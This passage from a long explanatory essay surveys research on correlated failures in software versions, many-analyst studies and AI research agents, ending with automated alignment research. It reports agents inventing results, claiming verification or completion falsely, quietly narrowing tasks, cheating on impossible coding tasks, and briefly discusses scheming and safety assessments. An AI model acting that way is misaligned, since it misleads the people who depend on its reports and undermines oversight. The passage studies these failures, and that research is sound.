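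Bishop also suggests that the launch program may be something of a worst case. Its specification joins many conditions with OR, so a fault in one condition can stay hidden whenever another condition is true. Two versions with unrelated faults will then look correct on many of the same inputs, and many of their failures will also coincide.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They requested one program from each of 69 combinations of agent system, AI model and programming language. 48 of the programs passed the 200 admission tests, and most of the other combinations never produced the required program. Over one million inputs, there were 429 on which two or more of the 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.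 Pairs of programs often failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it the average is about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. The published totals also imply that about 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In a group with two of these programs, the wrong answer wins the vote on those inputs, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

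The main shared fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which three of the specification's 15 launch conditions require. A program should find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but in two of these conditions many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

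Two other conditions concern the angle formed by three points. A programmer could reasonably measure either the interior angle or the one on the other side, which together make 360 degrees. Both readings give the same decision in exact arithmetic. But under the specification, two numbers count as equal if they differ by a small enough fraction of their size, so two nearly equal values can count as different under one reading and equal under the other. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different reading from the researchers' reference program, and the researchers counted the resulting mismatches as failures. Whether those programs were wrong depends on which angle the specification's writers meant.

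Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification in their abstract, and most errors to its weaknesses in their introduction, but their detailed analysis supports a weaker claim. Only the angle conditions involved a clear ambiguity. The far more common circle fault was a misreading or a plain mistake, as were several rarer faults, such as a wrong formula and missing checks. These are execution errors, because the specification stated the right problem and the programs solved a different one. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent had any failures, which also suggests that the specification was clear enough.

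### Faults in the specification itself

Older experiments provide better evidence that a specification can cause shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a NASA experiment with 20 versions of an inertial guidance program. Researchers found 61 distinct faults, seven of them shared. Most of these seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Bishop reports that grouping versions in threes reduced the failure rate only by a factor of about four on average.

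One experiment in Bishop's survey, KFK, shows how testing changes the mix of faults. It produced three versions of a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Of 104 faults, 12 were in the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed 91% of the other faults but only 17% of the specification faults, whose share rose from 12% to 56%. The shift is much less clear in the spacecraft records, though KFK was a single small project.

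In another reactor project, called PODS, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote one version of the program. When researchers compared the outputs, they found seven faults, all caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five appeared in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the document differently. The other two appeared in two of the three versions, so a comparison could expose them but a majority vote could choose the wrong answer. Separate versions can reveal an ambiguous specification if somebody investigates the disagreements instead of just counting votes.

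Workers given the same task can fail together even when the task is unambiguous. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems, chosen partly because each had a precise specification and a single correct behaviour. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. Voting among five programs raised the proportion of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the expected gain. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, but combining different models helped somewhat. Many of the models were small or old by 2026 standards,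 and the stronger ones had more distinctive failures.

In most of these experiments, researchers counted failures by comparing programs with a reference that followed the same specification. If the specification had given the wrong launch conditions for missile defense, 48 programs that implemented it perfectly would still have agreed with one another and with the reference.

### Same data and question, different answers

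Scientists who analyse data usually choose more of the framing themselves. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means equal odds for both groups, and 2 means that the odds are twice as high for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

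The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors an analysis adjusts for. The choice of covariates can change the question. For example, an analyst who adjusts for playing position compares defenders with defenders, while one who doesn't compares players in general. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs and expertise nor other analysts' ratings of each analysis readily explained the spread in results, so reviewers would probably not have narrowed the range much by rejecting the analyses they considered weak.

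In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. The scans came from 108 people making decisions about risk, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, and each hypothesis was a yes-or-no question about activity in a particular brain region. The choice of methods substantially affected the teams' conclusions. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also ran prediction markets on the results, and the researchers who bet in them overestimated how likely significant findings were, even when they had worked with the data.

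It can be hard to explain why teams disagree. In a 2022 study led by Nate Breznau, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers classified the teams' choices afterwards, but 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) point this out in *ForkSCOPE* and argue that fixed lists of analytical choices can miss ones that nobody anticipated.

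Some analyses in such a study are also less sound than others. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three avoidable pitfalls that contributed to the variation. If they are right, the published ranges overstate how much careful analysts would disagree.

### AI analysts

These studies take a lot of work to run with people. Albert Menkveld and colleagues ran a study of financial markets with 164 teams, which took about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a similar experiment with 150 Claude agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558. The agents tested six hypotheses using trading data from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the American stock market.

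One hypothesis was about trading volume. Agents who measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true, because the dollar value traded can rise while the number of shares falls if share prices go up. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents who used the same measure it spanned at most 0.25 points.

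This experiment separates framing from execution unusually well. The agents carried out each calculation almost identically, and the formulation determined whether the answer was positive or negative. If the brief had told everyone to measure volume in dollars, all 150 agents would probably have reported nearly the same rise. A vote among them would then have seemed to strongly confirm a result that depended on a single choice in the brief.

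Other choices are harder to notice. For a hypothesis about market efficiency, some agents measured how well one price change predicts the next. Those that kept the sign of this relationship found that the measure fell by 0.6% a year, while those that ignored the sign found that it rose by 1.6%.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told agents exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets, including the red-card data, and an AI auditor accepted 3,303. Even among these, estimates of one effect ranged from negative to positive, because the agents still chose the covariates and the statistical model. But when agents received one human team's documented method for the red-card data, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

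Documented methods still leave gaps. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published figures on immigration and social policy. With only a description of the methods, the agents usually got the direction and statistical significance right but almost never the exact values. With the original code, they reproduced every result except one apparent misprint. Four of the choices missing from the description appeared in neither the original paper nor its supplement. One was how to treat the income value 999,996, a code for people who had not answered.

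### When the brief suggests an answer

A brief can also influence the framing by suggesting what the answer should be. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents the same data and question, along with a short paragraph assigning them one of two opposing beliefs. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views.

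The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round and then diverged. In one case, an agent with anti-immigration views took a negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent with pro-immigration views saw essentially the same association, attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Some divergence remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

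Reviewers had little reason to reject either side. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reported analyses. Three human experts reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and in 78% of the sample at least two of the three found no such error. But the experts often disagreed with one another, and all the reviewers, human and AI, saw only a summary of the chosen analysis and none of the 99 alternatives.

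Other studies have found weaker effects from beliefs alone. Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents an anti-immigration belief, which changed their methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. Bertran and colleagues found only modest effects from telling agents to expect a particular result. The discrepancy may be partly because the studies used different models, and because the agents in the study by Miao and colleagues had many chances to search for and select a result that fit their beliefs.

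Explicit pressure had larger effects. Bertran and colleagues found that agents strongly instructed to confirm a hypothesis supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical agents did, depending on the dataset. Alizadeh and colleagues found that telling Claude Code to select supportive results raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. The agent mostly left out the rule for what counted as support. Someone who checked only the calculations would have found nothing wrong, because the change was in the definition of success.

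### Voting within a framing and comparing framings

If workers share a framing, a vote among them can remove individual mistakes but cannot reveal a fault in the framing. If they choose different framings, comparing their answers can show that the result depends on the framing. In the trading-volume results, only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, so a majority vote among them would give the answer that volume rose. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents, of which 34 counted shares, so a vote among those would give the answer that volume fell. A person who compared the two groups would learn that the answer depends on the measure, and could then ask which measure suited their purpose.

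The number of agents who chose each measure is evidence about the agents' habits, not about which framing is right. An economist interested in how much money changes hands should use dollars even if every agent prefers shares. Further discussion between agents may not help either. When Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers comment on each report, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. They then showed every agent the five top-rated reports, and 87% of the agents who had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars. On some other hypotheses the agents converged, but mainly by copying the reports they had seen.

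Disagreement can also come from poor execution. Bertran and colleagues excluded a third of their runs for problems such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. Anyone who compares framings has to rule out such errors before concluding that the framing caused the disagreement.

Agreement is not a safe guide either, because agents with similar training may make the same choice. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend to the market data, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had chosen. This may be partly because the brief asked for an average change per year. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents repeated the published findings from memory instead of analysing the red-card data. Such agents would agree with one another and with the original study without providing any new evidence.

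However, AI analysts' methods are sometimes as varied as people's. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications as Codex. How much a group of agents' methods vary seems to depend on the task, the model and how researchers measure variety.

Even a diverse group accepts what the organisers decided beforehand. All 29 teams in the football study used the same records, including the ratings of players' skin tone. If those ratings were poor, every team's answer could be wrong in the same direction, and comparing the answers would not reveal the error.

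## Where errors enter when AI agents do the work

Comparing finished answers can show that workers framed a task differently, but not when each settled on a framing or whether they had a chance to notice a mistake. The software that runs an AI agent, however, usually logs its messages, commands and results, so researchers can go back through a failed run and look for the step where it went wrong.

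### When errors start in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions using the web, files and short programs. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest error whose effects carried through to the final failure. They recorded how that error spread and whether anything in the log contradicted it.

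Errors usually started early. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through. Of all 95 errors, 13 began while the system was setting up the task and 24 while an agent was planning, so 37 (39%) began in the stages closest to framing. Another 34 began as an agent carried out a step, and the other 24 began later, for example when an agent interpreted or checked a result.

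These stages only roughly match framing and execution. Planning includes choosing the next action mid-run, and an agent can get that wrong through an ordinary slip. An agent that invents a fact while carrying out a step makes an execution error, but later steps may take that fact as given. Invented facts, results or inputs started 25 of the failures. The original brief was at fault in only four, so nearly all the errors came from the agents or their tools.

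The clearest framing errors occurred in CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager agent assembles a team and gives it the task. In 10 runs, the manager passed on a garbled description or a different task. Because the team never saw the original question, it could answer the one it received and verify that answer but still fail the original task.

An early belief can also persist because no agent rechecks it. Wang and colleagues give an example from another collection. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

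In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on (88% combined). One agent, asked to verify a list of gyms, noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the system made a new plan that kept the mistaken belief. In 56 runs, going back to the moment before the error would not have been enough, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agents would have repeated the error.

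Claude, an AI model, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check a sample of it. They compared it with human labels that came with the 88 runs. In 59% of runs, the error Claude marked as the starting point was within one step of the mistake the human annotators considered decisive, and in 37 runs it was earlier. Some of that difference is by design, because Claude looked for the earliest error, while the human annotators looked for the one whose correction would have saved the run.

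Both collections date from 2025 and contain older systems, so current agents may do better. Because the collections contain only failures, they can't show how often agents make an early error and recover. In about 16 runs of one system, the early error may not have been the only cause of failure, because a content filter crashed the agent in charge and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had produced.

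### How agents check their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten newer terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer, check their own work. AI judges found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated the computer's state at that point, ran the official tests and compared the results with the agent's own conclusion.

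The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected, so they fixed only about 30% of their wrong solutions. Agents were right 93% of the time when they reported an error, but only 52% of the solutions that passed their own checks were correct. The checks and repairs were still worthwhile, because average accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

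These figures combine misreadings of the task with coding mistakes, and self-checking is likely to work better on coding mistakes. Luo and colleagues illustrate a successful check with a script that must wait until a database is ready and then run a command. The agent wrote its own code to read the database's address and tried it on a sample. The database software returned an error because there was no database called "db:5432". The code had used the machine's name and port number as the database name, so the agent replaced the code and tested the script again.

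This check worked because the reply came from the database software, which did not contain the agent's mistake. Suppose instead that the agent had misunderstood the word "ready". A database may accept connections shortly before it can answer queries. An agent that took "ready" to mean "accepting connections" would write a script that waits for a connection, then test whether the script continues once it gets one. The test would pass no matter how many addresses the agent tried.

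*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that inherited an error. An agent running Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and took the list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. It reported that 41 of 41 were complete, although four of the planned experiments had never run. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

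The original omission was an execution error, since the launch program did not match the plan. But the agent then built its checker from the same list, so the check rested on the assumption that the list was complete. Comparing the list with the original plan would have exposed the gap immediately.

### Two research questions with known human attempts

Research agents choose more of their own framing than agents that fix a program or answer a set question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to an AI model built for tables. Each agent ran Claude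 Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and separate credit for computing.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, the lack of a new contribution, and the writing. Most of these problems are framing errors or follow from them. The authors did not blame the engineering, which worked, or the initial ideas, which resembled their own early approaches.

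The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using data with artificial changes. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. It had replaced the question of how to build a detector with a claim that six failed attempts could not support. One human reviewer called this "a huge leap".

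AI reviewers found many of the same problems. One agent reviewing the personas paper objected that the traits it tested were "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". The reviewing agents never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The research agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but did not improve their data. Serious objections also appeared among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

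The agents could sometimes revise their conclusions. After a bad review, the personas agent compared its method with a rival one and overturned its own headline claim. The agents also handled some execution errors well. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught the problem every time. It had explicit instructions to double-check the helpers' work and could compare their reports with the logs and data.

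This is detailed evidence from a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have affected their scores. The agents had to produce a paper, so an agent with no good answer could not simply say so. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, many of the same problems appeared, although that agent found a dataset with real changes to work on. Neither model is now the strongest available.

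### Agents that narrow their own task

In *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied much of the framing. They proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and specified what a successful study would have to show. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, producing 135 papers. The agents received all these requirements in advance, had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times.

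A single unmet condition was enough for a paper to fail, and none of the papers met every condition. By this standard, 114 failed on integrity, most often because the paper did not match its code, reported numbers that contradicted the logs or claimed work the agent had not done. Anyone with the code and logs can detect these execution errors and false reports. Even with a looser threshold of 90% of the scientists' conditions for success, only a few papers would have passed.

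Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 21 of them (33%), the agent narrowed the task without permission by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or pursuing a smaller objective. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. In 58, it accepted weak checks as proof that the work was complete. A run could show more than one of these behaviours.

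The scientists would see narrowing the task as a failure to carry out their brief. But if the agent then plans, tests and reviews its work against the smaller objective, that objective has become the new framing of the problem. The change is detectable here only because the scientists had written down what they wanted. An agent that chose its own research question and then narrowed it might leave no record of the original question for comparison.

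A scientist who reads only the agent's report may not notice the change. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts, workarounds and remaining risks. Readers with the full record recovered 93% of the answers, while readers with only the agents' reports recovered 52%. The agents could answer 94% of the questions when asked. A supervisor could therefore get much of the missing information by asking for it, but is unlikely to ask about a workaround they don't know exists.

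### Failure patterns in 800 research runs

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tried to measure how common different failures are. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks and ran each with eight combinations of AI model and agent software. For most tasks, they gave the agent what was already known and an unresolved question, but not the paper's method or conclusions. An AI judge then examined the logs, code, data and report of every run and sorted the problems into 45 patterns.

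Fei and colleagues group the patterns by stage of research and by underlying cause, and both groupings mix framing errors with execution errors. The table sorts some of the main patterns by kind of error.

| Pattern | Share of runs | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The measure doesn't reflect the research aim | 68% | Framing |
| The experiment doesn't test the stated hypothesis | 53% | Framing |
| No result could have disproved the hypothesis | 45% | Framing |
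| The agent stays within a narrow set of hypotheses | 23% | Framing |
| The code differs from the method described | 72% | Execution |
| The code has errors or gives unstable results | 26% | Execution |
| The agent invents results during analysis | 16% | Execution |
| The agent identifies a serious flaw but doesn't fix it | 83% | Either |

The percentages probably overstate the rate of serious failure. The judge's instructions called for 25 to 40 problems in a typical run, and an automatic check normally rejected any analysis with fewer than three problems in the planning stage. A judge that has to find three planning problems will probably find some in good plans. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each pattern.

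Some of the framing errors are also debatable. In one run, the agent studied how the adoption of digital technology varies between small firms of different sizes. The judge objected that it should have measured the error of a prediction, as the original paper had. But the task withheld the paper's conclusions, so the agent may have chosen a reasonable question that was different from the paper's. The experiments with many analysts showed that a different measure is not necessarily wrong.

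One agent tried to determine which of several health measures best predicts heart disease. It tested the measures on artificial patients, which it had generated using a formula that already determined which measure would predict best. Even a flawless statistical analysis of that data would reveal nothing about real patients.

In another run, the task was to write a program that learns the solution to an equation from training data. The background notes stated the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula and never read the data. The agent may have misread the task or deliberately taken a shortcut. The formula was almost perfectly accurate, so it would have passed a test of accuracy. Its score alone would not have shown that the agent had given the solution instead of a method for learning it.

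Most commonly, in 83% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw but submitted the work without fixing it. One agent reported that a simple model had beaten a more complex one at forecasting the energy needed for heating and cooling. The complex model had barely learned anything, which was an execution error, so beating it meant very little. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with that finding. Retraining the complex model or adding another comparison would have taken very little work.

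This pattern may be easier to fix than a narrow choice of hypotheses, because the software that runs the agent could reject a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws it identified. Fei and colleagues point out that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, its record contains nothing to compare with the first. One agent studying how batteries wear out read the original paper and acknowledged its method, then pursued a different question. When the results contradicted its hypothesis, it reinterpreted them within the framing it had already chosen. In its final review, the agent found a smaller problem but never considered whether it was studying the right question.

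### Briefs with missing information

Researchers can't use records of ordinary runs to measure how often an agent would notice a fault in its brief, because they don't know about every fault. They can instead plant faults themselves. *ClarEval* (2026) uses an AI model to rewrite clear coding problems, for example by removing the goal or some of the conditions a solution must meet. The model also lists what an agent would have to ask to recover the missing information. The agent is told to ask questions if the task is ambiguous, so this tests whether it can find the gap after a hint that there may be one.

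*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such questions help on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from real software projects on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had cost the client at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question an AI model that played the client and had the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help and pass hidden tests.

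The researchers ran two of the models under three conditions:

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, questions allowed | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

This design separates framing from execution better than most studies of agents. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25% of tasks even with complete requirements, probably mostly because it misunderstood them or carried them out incorrectly. It failed 94% when the request was incomplete, so most of these failures came from the missing information. Asking questions recovered 62% of the lost performance for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

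The 6% figure probably understates how well the agents guess what clients want. Some of the missing details were how to start the program and what format its inputs and outputs should take, so a sensible program could fail the tests because it used a different input format. But clients could face the same problem, since software that does the right thing in the wrong format may be no use to their other systems.

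The benefit of asking may be smaller with real clients, because the simulated client always replied and another AI model checked each answer for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it. Li and colleagues also found that, in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter. The rest came up later, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start may miss things the client has not thought of yet.

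An agent can ask the client a question and still misunderstand the answer. Li and colleagues separately quizzed each agent on the requirements after it had finished asking questions. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the request, the agents got the quiz question about it wrong in 3–6% of cases, depending on the model. Their software passed the related tests 34–68% of the time when the quiz answer was wrong, compared with 86–91% when it was right. A quiz before coding starts could therefore catch some misreadings that an agent would repeat in tests it wrote itself.

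### What agents overlook and when they ask

Agents seem better at identifying the general aim of a task than the conditions around it. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents establish before they write code with a validated list of what they should have established. Three agents, each run with six language models, covered the intent and scope of a task most reliably and did less well on matters such as the structure of the existing code and the meaning of the data.

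Their plans had a similar weakness. Claude Code's plans covered 80% of the expected points about where to change the program, 65% of those about how to change it, and only 42% of those about constraints and how to validate the result. The other two agents scored lower but in the same order. An agent may respect a constraint without mentioning it in its plan, but a human reviewer has little chance to correct constraints that the plan leaves out, and an agent that writes its tests from such a plan may leave them out of the tests too.

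Training can make agents more likely to ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when a question is worth asking. It asked before answering on 86% of deliberately vague instructions. Across all instructions, including complete ones, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first but waste the user's time.

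These experiments mostly remove information, which leaves a gap that a careful agent can notice. A false premise may be harder to detect because the brief looks complete. Kirgis and colleagues write that language models are known to be weak at questioning premises, and note that models still lose marks on trick questions while doing very well on harder technical tests. They suspect this weakness kept their research agents working within a poor design after reviewers had criticised it.

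Bad data can look complete in the same way. In one of the 800 research runs, an agent simulated how zinc levels in cells change in cancer. It had looked up the normal concentration and reported it as about 10–100 picomolar, but its simulation used 0.46. The agent then claimed increases of several hundred times or more, when the range it had cited would have given roughly 6 to 60 times. Nobody had planted this fault, and the agent had the correct figure but did not compare it with the one it used.

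### Whether newer models question a brief more

Newer models seem to be better at finding out what a client wants. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% on the quiz about requirements, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 88%. Astra also passed 67% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Sol, although that difference could be due to chance. *SWE-Clar* told all the agents to ask about unclear requirements, so the scores reflect how well they ask and understand, not how readily they would challenge a brief that appeared finished.

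The evidence of progress is stronger for honest reporting. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers, while the later Opus 5.5 passed on four. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. Astra was also the judge, which may have helped its score. Most of the integrity conditions concerned whether a paper matched its code and logs, so an agent could improve on them without choosing better questions.

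The 800 research runs suggest that framing may improve more slowly than execution. Each system attempted the same 100 tasks. The best systems invented results in 3 runs and the worst in 36, and code errors or unstable results occurred in 8 to 44 runs per system. By contrast, every system chose an unsuitable measure in 64 to 74 runs, according to the judge, and designed an experiment that did not test its hypothesis in 46 to 60.

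Part of this contrast may come from the method. The judge normally had to find at least three planning problems in every run, so even a system that planned very well could not have scored close to zero. The eight systems were also models from different companies, not successive versions of one model. A fairer test would give older and newer models the same briefs, some sound and some with a planted fault, without telling them that anything might be wrong.

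## Automated alignment research and the judgement it needs

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, including when nobody is watching them. One leading proposal is to give AI agents more of this work as they improve. Human reviewers could usually see what was wrong with the research agents' papers described above, but they may find it harder to spot errors in alignment research, because nobody can directly measure whether a system will act as people intend.

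A researcher can't put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what good results on these proxies imply about the real system. Both the choice of proxy and the belief that its results carry over to the real system are part of the framing. The heart doctors who counted extra beats also relied on a proxy, but researchers could eventually check it by counting deaths in a trial, which wouldn't be safe to do with a sufficiently powerful AI system.

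### How the plan could fail without sabotage

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the plan to automate alignment research. Developers first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help gather evidence about whether the next generation is safe, and that generation does the same for its successor. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming.

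The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong. They assume that the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. They set aside the possibility that the research fails to find a solution, because the developers would know if it did.

Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can still do some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photo shows a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Work that seems crisp can contain such judgements too. For example, an agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations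 to create and how to interpret the model's responses.

Developers often train agents on human approval, which can reward work that only looks right. Suppose reviewers always object to small samples but rarely ask whether an honesty test measures honesty. Training on their ratings will teach an agent to use larger samples but not to fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Checking had the same effect in the earlier calculation with 100 tasks, where it removed most execution errors but left the framing errors.

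Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers might miss an agent's errors. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. They can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Once agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure would affect all later work that tries to improve scores on it.

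Researchers don't know how common such errors are, because they can't easily count undetected errors. To show that current agents make mistakes, Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. But that model is no longer recent, and they accept that people can catch many such errors fairly easily. They establish a way the plan could fail, but don't show how likely that failure is.

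Other sciences have recovered from badly flawed assumptions. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them abandon the idea. They could correct the mistake because the wrong theory led to failed predictions, which did little harm. In alignment research, a failed prediction might mean that developers have released a dangerous system. This argument is most convincing for systems that could do irreversible damage. Developers can still learn from mistakes with weaker systems, whose misbehaviour is often obvious, but they then have to judge whether the lessons apply to stronger ones.

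### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment could also be wrong even if every study behind it is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it. Each study returns "safe" with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is not. One "safe" result therefore triples the odds of safety. If the studies are independent, ten such results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves about a 0.002% chance that the system is unsafe.

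Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each study gives the result "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the system is safe. The chance of ten "safe" results is then:

- for a safe system, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- for an unsafe system, (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰) + (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.035

The second figure is about a tenth of the first, so the odds of safety are about ten to one and the risk is about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the risk calculated for independent studies. Almost all of the 9% comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

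| "Safe" results, with no others | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

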